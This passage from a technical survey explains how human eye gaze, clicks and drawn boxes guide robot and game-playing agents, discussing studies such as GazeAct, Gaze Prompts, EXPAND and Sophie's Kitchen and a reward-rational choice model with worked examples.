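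*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) extended the recordings to 117 hours of play by four people in 20 games. As in AGIL, the game stood still until the player pressed a key. At normal speed, people react 250 to 300 milliseconds late, so a recording pairs each key press with the wrong frame. In one Breakout example, the player pressed "left" 17 frames after the frame where it was needed. The pauses also gave players time to look at several things before deciding, which took more than a second in one crowded scene.

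A moving car or robot can't wait like this. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) therefore describes a method for real-time tasks. A single network learns to predict both the person's action and their gaze.

In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Short and colleagues (2020) found that much of AGIL's improvement came from its larger network and from having predicted gaze available during play. Their own method adds no parameters and uses gaze only in training, through a loss that grows when the network's activity misses places the player looked. It improved plain cloning by an average of 95 percent over 20 Atari games. Percentages like this can make a small gain look large when scores start low. AGIL's largest gain, 1,144 percent, was a rise from 1.6 to 19.9 points in Breakout, where the best human player scored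 508.

### Training a policy's attention

Recent robot studies apply the same idea to vision-language-action policies. These policies divide each camera image into a grid of patches. Their *attention* is a set of weights, one per patch, that determines how much each patch contributes to the next step of the computation. If q is a list of d numbers that summarises the instruction, and kⱼ is a similar list for patch j, the weight of the patch is

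Sⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d).

Adding up the heatmap inside each patch gives a target distribution G over the same patches. The training loss then has two parts:

loss = action loss + λ · KL(G ‖ S), where KL(G ‖ S) = Σⱼ Gⱼ ln(Gⱼ/Sⱼ).

The first part measures how far the policy's movements are from the demonstrated ones. The second part, the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, measures how badly the attention S covers the gaze G, and λ sets its weight.

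Suppose an image has four patches and the person's gaze falls on them in the proportions 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the policy attends to all four equally, the divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) + 0 ≈ 0.58.

| Policy's attention to the four patches | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.35, 0.10, 0.05, 0.50 | 0.69 |
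| 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 | 2.12 |

Saran and colleagues chose this divergence because a patch where the person didn't look adds nothing to the sum. They wanted the network to be free to use such patches, since people also notice things without looking straight at them. But the weights must add up to 1, so attention to these patches leaves less for the ones where the person did look. In the third row, the policy spreads half of its attention over the first three patches in the person's exact proportions and gives the other half to the fourth. The divergence is still 0.69, and it reaches zero only when S equals G.

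Each training step changes a patch's score, q·kⱼ/√d, in proportion to λ(Gⱼ − Sⱼ). When attention starts out equal, this raises the first patch's score and lowers the fourth's. With λ at 0.001 the change is small, and the action loss can easily outweigh it if the policy needs the fourth patch. With λ at 10, the effect of the person's gaze can outweigh what the policy learns from the movements.

### GazeAct

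For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks by 20 people. Each person controlled a two-armed robot while watching the view from one of its cameras on a screen with an eye tracker, so every gaze point matches a place in an image that the policy also receives. The researchers then trained the π0.5 policy on the demonstrations with and without the attention loss.

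They tested each version 100 times on each of 18 tasks, with changes such as moved objects or new distractors in half the tests. The average success rate rose from 48.1 to 58.6 percent. The gain was similar in the changed scenes (40.3 to 50.3 percent) and the familiar ones (55.8 to 66.8 percent).

The loss improved performance on all 18 tasks, by amounts ranging from 3 percentage points for hammering a nail to 25 for placing a cup on a plate. Many of the individual gains could be chance, but if the loss made no difference and the tasks were independent, all 18 would improve only about once in 260,000 tries. However, a lucky training run could improve performance on several tasks at once, and the researchers don't report repeated runs.

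Any loss on attention might help by making a policy less scattered, so Pani and colleagues tried other targets on six of the tasks:

| Target for the policy's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |
| The centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Predictions of a ready-made saliency network | 67.2% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |

Equal and central targets made the policy worse, so the benefit of real gaze comes from where the person looks, not from the loss itself. The saliency network, which estimates which parts of an image draw the eye, gave a little over half the gain of real gaze.

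### A crosshair on the camera image

In *Gaze Prompts*, operators wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker while giving 200 demonstrations of each of six tasks. Zhou and colleagues drew a cyan crosshair on the robot's head-camera image wherever the operator had looked, then trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on the marked images. When the robot worked alone, a small network placed the crosshair by predicting gaze from the last three frames and the instruction.

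For comparison, they also trained π0 without gaze and with an attention loss. They tested each policy 50 times per task:

| Task | No gaze | Attention loss | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of the named colour | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack two cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a toilet roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
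| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| **Average** | **26.3%** | **33.3%** | **56.0%** |

The crosshair's lead over no gaze was statistically significant on every task except folding the towel. The lead also held in the bowl task after the researchers removed the green backdrop behind the table. The policy with the crosshair still succeeded 66 percent of the time, while the success rate without gaze fell from 38 to 22 percent.

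Zhou and colleagues trained a policy on images with the mark, then removed the mark to test whether the robot needs it during the task. Success at stacking bowls fell from 72 to 58 percent, about the same as with the attention loss and 20 points higher than without gaze. More than half of the gain on this task may therefore come from training with the mark rather than from having it during the task. But a drop this large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time even if removing the mark made no difference. The training data also included no unmarked images from this camera, so part of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar images.

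The ball task tested what the mark has to show. A ping-pong ball rolled down a slope and across the table, and the researchers trained a separate policy for each kind of mark:

| Position of the crosshair | Success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 52% | 38.5–65.2% |
| Where the ball will be in 0.54 seconds | 38% | 25.9–51.8% |
| Where the ball is now | 12% | 5.6–23.8% |
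| Random | 10% | 4.3–21.4% |
| No crosshair | 14% | 7.0–26.2% |

Marking the ball's future position helped, but marking the ball itself didn't, even though the detector put the crosshair on the ball in about 95 percent of the frames that the researchers checked. People's gaze settled on the place where they would catch the ball about 0.95 seconds before their arm moved, and the ball arrived there about 0.54 seconds after the movement began, so gaze showed the policy where to catch it.

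It is less clear that human gaze does this better than simple physics. The future-position mark came from a standard formula that extends the ball's path at constant speed. The confidence intervals for the mark and for gaze overlap widely, and the gap of seven successes in 50 attempts could easily be due to chance. Gaze may still have an advantage early on, because when the formula had to predict the catching place from the moment people's gaze settled there, it missed by an average of 420 pixels in an image 2,160 pixels wide.

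The crosshair policy also has an advantage unrelated to human gaze, because its gaze predictor contains a second pretrained vision network that the policy still uses after training. Saran and colleagues raised a similar objection to AGIL. The random crosshair shows that a mark alone isn't enough, but no comparison policy had an equally capable second network trained without gaze.

### Why the attention loss helped in one study and hurt in another

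The attention loss improved performance on all 18 tasks in *GazeAct*, but it lowered success on two of the six tasks in *Gaze Prompts*. Both papers used recorded human gaze and closely related policies, so the difference needs explaining.

Some of the decline is probably due to chance. On clearing the table, complete successes fell from eight to four in 50 attempts when the loss was added. This is weak evidence of harm, because the robots sorted an average of 3.4 of the seven items both with and without the loss. The fall on the towel task, from 21 successes to 10, would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time. But one such result among six tasks isn't very surprising, and each policy was trained only once.

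The weight λ is a more likely cause. Pani and colleagues tried three weights on six tasks:

| λ | Average success | Tasks better than without the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | |
| 0.001 | 73.5% | 6 of 6 |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 2 of 6 |
| 10 | 38.0% | 0 of 6 |

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) reported the same pattern in simulation earlier that year. Average success was 82.0 percent without the loss and 90.8, 82.2 and 41.6 percent at the same three weights. In both studies, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.01 removed the benefit. Zhou and colleagues used Pani and Yang's weight without retuning it for their own robot, cameras and tasks. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, and this loss is sensitive enough to its weight for uneven tuning to affect the comparison.

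The loss may also act on the wrong part of the network. Pani and Yang applied it to the last layer that combines words and images, because that layer feeds most directly into the robot's actions. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in π0's last layers collapses onto a few patches whatever the picture shows, and that the link between the instruction and places in the image is clearest in the middle layers. Training the last layer's attention to match the person's gaze might therefore disturb some function other than locating relevant parts of the image. Yet Pani and Yang got good results in simulation using the last layer of π0, and the benefit nearly disappeared when they averaged the attention over all layers. Neither study tried the loss on the middle layers alone.

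Towel folding may be part of the problem. The crosshair added only 2 points there, so gaze seems to have given the policy little new information. There is one towel, and the folds always come in the same order. A loss that adds no useful information can still do harm if it draws attention away from other edges of the cloth. Even at its best weight, the loss in Pani and Yang's simulation also lowered success on two of ten tasks in which the robot had to find a bowl, while raising the average from 85.9 to 95.5 percent.

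The best explanation seems to be that the weight was untuned and gaze adds little on this task, but nobody has tested this. Zhou and colleagues have released their recordings, so other researchers could train the towel policy at several weights, with several runs at each.

### Does the gaze have to be human?

Pani and Yang had no recorded gaze for most of their experiments, so they used a network that predicts where people look in first-person video. They applied it to existing robot recordings and trained the policy on the resulting heatmaps. The 9.6-point gain in the bowl tasks came from this predicted gaze.

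Success depended on the quality of the gaze prediction. DeepGaze, which predicts gaze from single images rather than short clips, gave a success rate of 86.3 percent, hardly better than using no gaze. Spreading the target equally over the image gave 57.1 percent. The researchers also recorded people watching simulated robots and retrained their predictor on these recordings, but the success rate stayed about the same, at 94.8 percent. The policy was already perfect on seven of the ten tasks, so better gaze prediction could add little.

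On a real robot there was more room for improvement, and recorded gaze did better than synthetic gaze. The "saliency network" in the GazeAct comparison is the same gaze predictor that Pani and Yang had used. It raised average success by 7.7 points, while recorded gaze raised it by 14 points and did better on each of the six tasks. Synthetic gaze is easier to obtain, but it gave only about half the gain here. It also depends indirectly on human gaze, because the predictor was trained on recordings of people.

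*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) does without eye tracking. A vision-language model takes 25 frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear. An object detector then finds and tracks these objects, and the model selects those relevant to the person's current action, such as a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement. Each selected object becomes a peak in a heatmap, and its earlier positions form a fading, widening trail. The training loss penalises the policy's visual network for activity outside the peaks.

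In a driving simulator, these model-made maps raised the driving score from 47.8 to 62.4 on familiar routes and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones. The best methods that used human gaze scored about two points lower on both. That gap is smaller than the standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8 points, so the maps appear to have done as well as human gaze.

The methods being compared also differ in how they build the heatmap, as well as in its source. Without the fading trails, Gong and colleagues' method scored only 49.8 on familiar routes, well below the best gaze method. Much of its success therefore came from the trails, and similar ones might improve methods that use human gaze too. Their test on a real robot arm included no gaze-based method and only ten attempts per task. The arm lifted a carrot seven times, compared with five for plain cloning. With distracting objects in the background, it succeeded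 seven times, compared with once for plain cloning.

Whether human gaze is worth recording probably depends on what information the policy lacks. If it needs to find the relevant object, a model can often name that object. This wasn't enough in the ball task, where marking the ball itself was no better than marking nothing. A list of relevant objects also doesn't show which part of a handle to grip or which of several cups comes next, but the gaze of someone doing the task often does.

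### When recorded gaze misleads

**A policy may use camera views that the demonstrator wasn't watching.** The GazeAct operators watched one camera at a time, but the policy receives images from three. A program used the measured depth and the cameras' positions to estimate where each gaze point would appear in the other views, then adjusted the estimate by matching details between the images. On 300 frames that a person checked, the adjusted points were off by 1.36 patches on average.

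The transfer failed for 29 percent of the right-wrist images and 21 percent of the left-wrist images, usually because something blocked the view or the images barely overlapped. In those cases, the program used the centre of the image as the target. Pani and colleagues' comparison showed that central targets make a policy worse, so skipping the loss on those images might have improved their results. *Gaze Prompts* avoided the problem by marking only the head camera, which leaves the wrist cameras without guidance.

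**The equipment limits who can record.** The GazeAct tracker had to be calibrated for each participant and needed hardware signals to synchronize its clock with the robot's. Gaze from glasses or a headset has to be mapped onto the robot's camera image, and Gong and colleagues left gaze-based methods out of their robot test partly for this reason. Most existing robot recordings contain no gaze, and the demonstrator's gaze can't be added afterwards, but gaze can be collected from people watching the recordings. In one simulated test in *GazeAct*, gaze from participants who only watched demonstrations still raised success from 57.9 to 69.6 percent.

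People differ in where they look. In AGIL, predicted heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.48 with the gaze of the player whose data trained the model and 0.39 with that of other players. Pooling many people's gaze averages out personal habits, but it can also hide differences in strategy that exist for good reason.

**A glance may have nothing to do with the action.** Saran and colleagues treated gaze as sufficient but not necessary evidence that something matters. They had good reason not to treat it as necessary, because people also rely on memory and peripheral vision, but treating it as sufficient goes too far. In one Freeway recording, the player was watching a red car when a pink one hit the player's chicken. An agent trained on this frame would learn to watch the wrong car.

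A useful glance can also come too early for the learner. While clearing the table, people looked at where they would put an object almost a second before they let go of it. A gaze heatmap from that second shows the destination but not the object in the gripper, which the robot still has to hold.

Gaze can help with *causal confusion*, in which a policy learns from something that merely accompanies the right action. Gong and colleagues created this problem by adding icons to the driving images that showed the driver's previous steering and braking. A cloned policy can learn to repeat the actions shown by the icons instead of responding to the road. Directing its attention to the road helps, and Saran and colleagues found a similar benefit in Atari games. But this works only if the demonstrator ignores the misleading cue. If a driver checks the speedometer after each time they brake, the policy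 would learn to attend to a consequence of braking as if it were the reason for it. The researchers in these studies did not ask the demonstrators which of their glances had mattered.

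## Pointing an agent's attention on purpose

A trainer who deliberately points at something leaves little doubt that it matters. They might click on an object, draw a box around part of an image, or look at a cup while saying a keyword. The learner then has fewer glances to sort through, but the trainer has to do extra work.

### Sophie's Kitchen

People tried to direct agents' attention before researchers gave them a way to do it. Between 2006 and 2008, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal published a series of experiments with a game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. The robot moves between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can pick up, put down or use five objects. The game has more than 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the spoon in the oven, end the attempt. The player scores the robot's actions from −1 to 1 with a slider, and the robot learns from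 the scores by Q-learning.

MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* describes the first experiment, in which 17 of 18 people taught the robot to bake the cake. Participants were told that they could only give feedback on how the robot was doing, but they also used the slider to encourage actions they hoped to see next. Some rewarded an object to show that the robot should do something with it. Q-learning credits such a reward to the action the robot has just finished, so praise meant for picking up the bowl could reinforce whatever the robot did before that.

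Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate signal for pointing. The robot now waited 1.5 seconds before each action. If the player right-clicked on an object during the wait, the robot chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise it chose by its Q-values, as before. They compared 28 players, some with the new signal and some without:

| Average per player | Slider only | Slider and pointing |
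|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

Pointing cut the number of actions by 55 percent and failures by 38 percent. Nearly all the failures came before the first success. After that, players with only the slider needed about ten attempts to finish the training, while those who could also point needed about four.

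Players point more usefully if they can see when the robot needs help. MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 paper describes a version in which the robot looked at an object before acting on it, and looked longer when it was less certain. Players then pointed more often when the robot was uncertain and less often when it wasn't.

A later experiment was much less encouraging. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), Senft, Baxter and colleagues rebuilt the game and recruited 40 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Only 12.5 percent taught the robot the whole task with scores and pointing. The rebuilt robot used a different learning rule, which didn't pass credit back from later steps to earlier ones, so the task was probably harder to teach. Senft and colleagues mainly blame people's failure to reward correct actions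 consistently. No group used scores alone, so the experiment can't show whether pointing helped.

It does show that pointing was limited, since a click worked only on objects in front of the robot and couldn't send it to the oven. In the researchers' own method, the robot looked at the object or location it was about to use, and the player had two seconds to click on a different one. Most people taught the whole task this way, and 38 of the 40 preferred it, often because it gave them more control. But a click in this version directly chooses the robot's next action, so it is a command rather than a hint about what matters.

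### Explaining a judgement with a mark

A trainer can also point at the reason for a judgement. Suppose a driving agent accelerates towards a junction with a stop sign, a parked van and a tree, and the trainer presses "bad". The agent had valued accelerating at 1.0 and braking at 0.8. The sign, the van or the tree could each be the reason for the criticism. Suppose the learner spreads the blame and lowers the value of accelerating by 0.12 for each of them. The results are:

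| What the agent sees | Value of accelerating | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, van and tree | 0.64 | Brakes, correctly |
| Sign alone | 0.88 | Drives through |
| Van and tree, no sign | 0.76 | Brakes for no reason |

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called EXPAND that lets the trainer mark the sign. It works in four steps:

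1. After every few attempts, the program replays a recent one to the trainer.
2. The trainer presses a key for "good" or "bad" and draws boxes around whatever justifies the judgement.
3. The program makes five copies of the image and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount in each copy.
4. The program trains the agent's network to agree with the judgement on the original and on the copies, and to value every action the same in all of them.

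If M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, a copy of the image x is

f(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · blur(x).

(The equation in the paper has M and 1 − M the other way round, which would blur the marked objects, but the text and pictures match the version here.)

Training uses two losses. The *advantage loss* L_A measures how far the network disagrees with the judgement. After a "good", it is the gap between the highest action value and the value of the praised action. After a "bad", it is zero unless the network still ranks the criticised action first. In that case it is

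L_A = Q(s, a) − (value of the next-best action − 0.05).

The *invariance loss* L_I is the average change in the action values when the program blurs the unmarked regions:

L_I = average over copies i and actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)|.

The program adds L_A + 0.1 · L_I to the ordinary Q-learning loss from the game's own rewards.

At the junction, the trainer boxes the stop sign. Suppose the blur completely removes the effect of the van and the tree. Accelerating then has a value of 0.88 in the blurred copy, still above the 0.75 for braking, so the advantage loss there is 0.13. The invariance loss is the average of 0.24 for accelerating and 0 for braking, or 0.12. The simplest way to bring both losses to zero is for only the sign to lower the value of accelerating. If it lowers that value by 0.3 and the other objects don't affect it, the value is 0.7 in both images. The agent now stops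 at the sign wherever it appears and ignores parked vans and trees.

### What the marks saved

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on five games, mostly with a simulated trainer in which a trained agent supplied the judgements and a hand-written program supplied the boxes. In Pong, and in a small game where a taxi must pick up the right passenger, EXPAND learned a nearly optimal policy in 35 percent fewer steps. Since the trainer gave feedback at fixed intervals, it needed about 35 percent fewer judgements too. In the driving game Enduro, it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while a version of TAMER that also used the game's rewards took 120,000. It also did better in Asterix. But in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, adding boxes gave no advantage over judgements alone.

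Blurring the whole image didn't help and sometimes did harm, so the benefit came from knowing where to blur. The researchers also tried training the network's attention to match the boxes, much as the gaze studies did, but the agent then failed to learn any of the five games. They suggest this kind of loss suits reinforcement learning poorly because the learning is less stable. That may be right, but they took the weight of the loss from earlier work on other tasks, and the robot studies found that a badly chosen weight could turn an improvement into a large drop in performance.

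In the only test with people, three graduate students trained agents to play Enduro for up to 30 minutes. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements with marks, about 16 percent fewer than the 2,405 they gave without them, but the agents learned much better with the marks. Three trainers is a small sample, and the software reduced their work by finding and tracking the cars and lanes, so they mostly had to remove boxes they didn't want. It also applied each judgement and its marks to all the frames from roughly the previous two seconds.

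Trainers can mark far fewer images if a network learns to imitate them. In *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024), a person clicked on the important parts of ten images per task. A network learned from these clicks to mark the other images, and a robot arm then learned from ten demonstrations per task with the marks as an extra input. The arm succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, compared with 14 without the marks. A ready-made network that predicts what stands out in an image picked out the robot's arm but missed the drawer handle, which the robot needed to find.

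### Looking at the object you mean

Marks in EXPAND and *ViSaRL* shape what an agent learns. *Gaze2Act*, from Nanyang Technological University, uses a person's gaze to tell an already trained humanoid robot which object they mean. The user wears glasses with an eye tracker, looks at an object and says a keyword. The program finds the object in the glasses' camera image and searches the robot's camera image for the object that looks most like it. It outlines the match and, if the task depends on a particular part, such as a hammer's handle, adds a bright spot where the user looked. It also sends the target's position and appearance directly to the part of the network that produces the movements. The program tracks the target until the user says the keyword again, so they don't have to keep looking at it.

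The researchers compared this with three policies that relied on language. One received only an instruction, such as "handover the croissant to the human". The other two, RoboGround and ControlVLA, also used a detector to find the object that the instruction described and gave its outline to the policy. All four used the same base model and the same recorded movements, with 50 trials per task:

| | Language only | RoboGround | ControlVLA | Gaze2Act |
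|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached for the right object (10 tasks) | 33.6% | 60.6% | 68.0% | 93.0% |
| Completed those 10 tasks | 24.2% | 44.6% | 46.4% | 89.0% |
| Completed 5 tasks that depended on a part of the object | 21.2% | 29.6% | 31.6% | 72.4% |
| Completed all 15 tasks | 23.2% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 83.5% |

Gaze helped most when an object was hard to describe or detect, such as a transparent bottle. For familiar patterned cups, which are easy to describe, RoboGround did slightly better, succeeding 94 percent of the time compared with 92 percent for gaze.

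Choosing the right object explains only part of the difference. When the robot reached for the right one, it went on to complete the task about 96 percent of the time with gaze, but only 68 to 74 percent with the other methods. One possible reason is that *Gaze2Act* kept its outline on the object as it moved, whereas RoboGround drew one at the start and reused it. *Gaze2Act* also didn't test having the user click on the object in the robot's camera image. The experiment therefore shows that having a person pick out the target helps, but not that gaze is the best way to do it.

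Changing the target during a movement was harder. When the user looked at a different cup after the robot had started to move, the robot handed over the new cup in 14 of 30 trials. With the two methods that used language-based outlines, it did so in four and five trials.

Pani and colleagues trained on gaze, so they needed eye tracking for the demonstrations but not when the robot worked alone. *Gaze2Act*, by contrast, needs no eye tracking during training, because annotators mark the targets on the recordings afterwards, but someone has to wear the glasses whenever the robot must identify the object they want. Their gaze doesn't change the policy, so if they ask for the same cup tomorrow, they have to look at it again. This makes the method more like choosing a goal than teaching a skill.

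### Where deliberate pointing fails

A mark shows where to look but not why. A box around the stop sign doesn't show whether its colour, its shape or the word on it matters, and EXPAND can't distinguish these because it leaves the whole sign sharp. Sophie's players had a similar problem, since a click on the bowl didn't specify whether to pick it up or put it down. In *Gaze2Act*, a user looks at one part of a cup to have the robot hand it over and at another to have it pour. This worked in 84 percent of trials, but only because 100 demonstrations had taught the robot which part went with which action, and a user would have to know this too.

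People may also leave out something important, and EXPAND trains the agent to ignore whatever the trainer didn't box. If a pedestrian was also crossing at the junction and the trainer boxed only the sign, the invariance loss would teach the agent that the pedestrian shouldn't affect its decision. The simulated trainer never forgot a relevant object, and Guan and colleagues did not test incomplete marks, so it's unclear how much such omissions would hurt the agent's performance.

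Results from *ViSaRL* suggest that adding marks to the full image is safer than using them to darken or replace it. An agent that still has the full image can make up for a missing mark. In simulation, Liang and colleagues compared several inputs for the same kind of network. The agent succeeded 46 percent of the time with the plain image and 58 percent when they added the marks to it. Success fell to 36 percent when they used the marks to darken the rest of the image, and to 5 percent with the marks alone.

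Marking also takes time. It added 16 percent in EXPAND's user study, and it would probably add more in other tasks. Enduro has few kinds of objects, and a detector can find them easily. In a cluttered kitchen, the trainer would have to draw more of the boxes by hand. Liang and colleagues needed only ten images per task, but they warn that clicking could become tedious in more complex scenes or with video.

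Looking at something is quicker than drawing a box around it, but people are always looking at something, so a gaze-controlled device can activate things they didn't mean to select. Researchers call this the *Midas touch* problem. *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (2026) reports that 99.2 percent of the errors in selecting targets by gaze were accidental activations. Hand pointing caused no accidental activations, and nearly all of its errors were misses. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) lists reflexive eye movements, distraction, stress, overlapping objects and inaccurate trackers among the causes.

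The usual remedy is to require the user to look at a target for a minimum time, often 600 to 1,200 milliseconds. *Predicting Selection Intention in Real-Time with Bayesian-based ML Model* (2024) notes that this doesn't fully solve the problem, and that holding a gaze is slow, unnatural and tiring. When people used this method on a phone in *GazeBlend* (2025), false selection rates averaged 41 percent on the home screen and 5 percent in a music player. When they used gestures to move between screens and gaze only to select, the rates fell to 21 and 3 percent.

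The keyword in *Gaze2Act* serves the same purpose as these gestures, because the program ignores every glance until the user speaks. The user can still select the wrong object. The people clearing a table by remote control looked ahead to where the cup would go, and a user who said the keyword while doing this would select the plate instead of the cup.

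## One mathematical model for the signals

So far, nearly every kind of signal has needed its own learning rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for most of them. They treat a signal as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for some behaviour of the robot, and the person is more likely to pick an option that stands for better behaviour:

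P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)).

r(c) is the total reward, under the reward function r, of the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over all options c′. The *rationality parameter* β describes how reliably the person picks options with high reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. With two clips and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

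Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Jeon and colleagues show that the exponential form then describes those choices without adding any further assumption. A smaller shortfall corresponds to a larger β.

| Signal | What the person chooses from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | That way of doing it |
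| Praise or criticism | "Good" or "bad" | "Good": what the robot did. "Bad": what the person had expected |
| Goal or instruction | The goals or instructions they could have given | All behaviours that satisfy it |
| Emergency stop | Stopping the robot or leaving it alone | Standing still from now on, or carrying on as planned |

A person comparing two options sees both, but when a person gives a demonstration, the program has to assume what else they could have done, and a wrong assumption distorts the result. For example, if a joystick allows only half the robot's top speed but the program assumes full speed was available, it may infer that the person likes driving slowly.

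The formula also covers evidence that nobody sends on purpose. If a carpet in a busy house has no footprints on it, people have probably chosen to walk around it, and a robot should too.

### Learning from a demonstration and a comparison

Suppose a robot has to cross a room. It can go over a rug, go around the rug but close to a vase, or take a long way round that avoids both. The program starts with three candidate reward functions:

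| What the person cares about | Over the rug | Past the vase | Long way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The rug | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| The rug and the vase | 0 | 1 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each candidate is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gives to the person's choice. The person first demonstrates the route past the vase. With β = 1, someone who cares only about the rug would choose this route with probability e³/(e⁰ + e³ + e²) ≈ 0.71. The probability is 0.24 for someone who cares about speed and 0.11 for someone who also cares about the vase.

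The program then has the person compare the two routes they didn't take, and the person prefers the long way round to crossing the rug. The probability of this answer is 0.12, 0.88 and 0.95 under the three candidates.

| | Speed | The rug | The rug and the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the demonstration | 23% | 66% | 11% |
| After the comparison | 4% | 82% | 14% |

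The comparison nearly rules out speed. It hardly separates the other two candidates, because both rank the long way round above the rug.

The program can combine any number of signals by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. This assumes that the person's mistakes are independent. Someone who hasn't noticed the vase will ignore it in every signal they give, so the program will overestimate the probability that the vase doesn't matter.

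### Signals that fit less well

Praise and criticism fit the formula awkwardly because the program can't observe what the person expected. The formula also predicts that a robot doing exactly what the person expected will be praised half the time, because "good" and "bad" then stand for equally good behaviour. This is doubtful, since people mostly criticised the virtual dog when it repeated its mediocre route. Scores are even harder to fit, because it isn't clear what behaviour a 6 out of 10 stands for. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, applied the choice formula to comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, but fitted ratings by ordinary regression.

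Jeon and colleagues don't discuss choosing a goal from a list, but this resembles their treatment of instructions. Each goal stands for the average of all the behaviours that reach it. For "get the key", this average includes routes on which the avatar grabs the key and then runs into a skull, which no trainer has in mind. Averaging over the routes the agent would take seems better, but then the choice also depends on what the trainer thinks the agent can do.

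One clear advantage of treating an instruction as a choice is that the formula includes the other instructions the person could have given. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, and the formula accounts for this.

Gaze mostly doesn't fit this model. The options are easy to list, since they are the places a person could look, but a glance doesn't stand for any particular behaviour. Suppose a driver glances at a pedestrian, and a program treats the glance as a choice to drive towards them, because people often look at an object, such as a cup, before reaching for it. Let driving towards the pedestrian be worth +1, 0 or −1 to the driver, and looking elsewhere be worth 0. With β = 1, the glance has a probability of 0.73, 0.5 or 0.27 respectively. The glance is most probable if the value is +1, so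 the program would lean towards concluding that the driver wants to hit the pedestrian.

A more sensible assumption is that people look at whatever could change their decision, whether good or bad. If the probability of a glance depends only on the reward's magnitude, it is 0.73 for both +1 and −1. A glance is then evidence that the pedestrian matters, but it doesn't indicate what to do. Metz and colleagues define a related signal, *descriptive feedback*, in which a person assigns a reward value to a set of features. A glance supplies the feature without the value, so the program needs another signal, such as the driver's braking, to learn whether the feature is good or bad.

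The formula does apply to deliberate looking, because a user of *Gaze2Act* who looks at a cup and says the keyword has chosen a goal. Jeon and colleagues accept that the formula won't cover every kind of feedback.

### How many bits an answer can carry

Expected information gain, which a program can use to choose its questions, also shows how much a single answer can teach:

information = H(answer) − H(answer | reward function),

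where H is uncertainty in bits and the second term is the uncertainty that people's mistakes leave. With n options, the first term is at most log₂ n, and the second is never negative. A two-way comparison can therefore carry at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and a choice among eight goals at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

A signal reaches these limits only if the options seem equally likely beforehand and the person never errs. If one answer in ten is wrong, a comparison carries at most 0.53 bits. A choice among eight goals carries at most 2.25 bits if the mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven. To single out one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions, a program needs at least 10 perfect comparisons, or about 19 with this error rate.

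In the example with the rug and the vase, a demonstration is a choice among three routes, so its limit is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The expected information before the person has given any signal depends strongly on β:

| β | Demonstration | Comparison of the rug route and the long way round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.068 bits | 0.071 bits |
| 1 | 0.56 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 3 | 1.38 bits | 0.90 bits |

Demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people are reliable, but slightly less informative when they are not. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same reversal in simulated grids. An unreliable demonstrator often does something about equally likely under many reward functions. A comparison can leave out such behaviors and offer only two options that the candidate reward functions rank differently.

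This qualifies the common recipe of starting with demonstrations and fine-tuning with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found that this order worked best in their simulations, but their simulated people made no mistakes. These calculations also ignore the time each signal takes.

### What unlimited data can't settle

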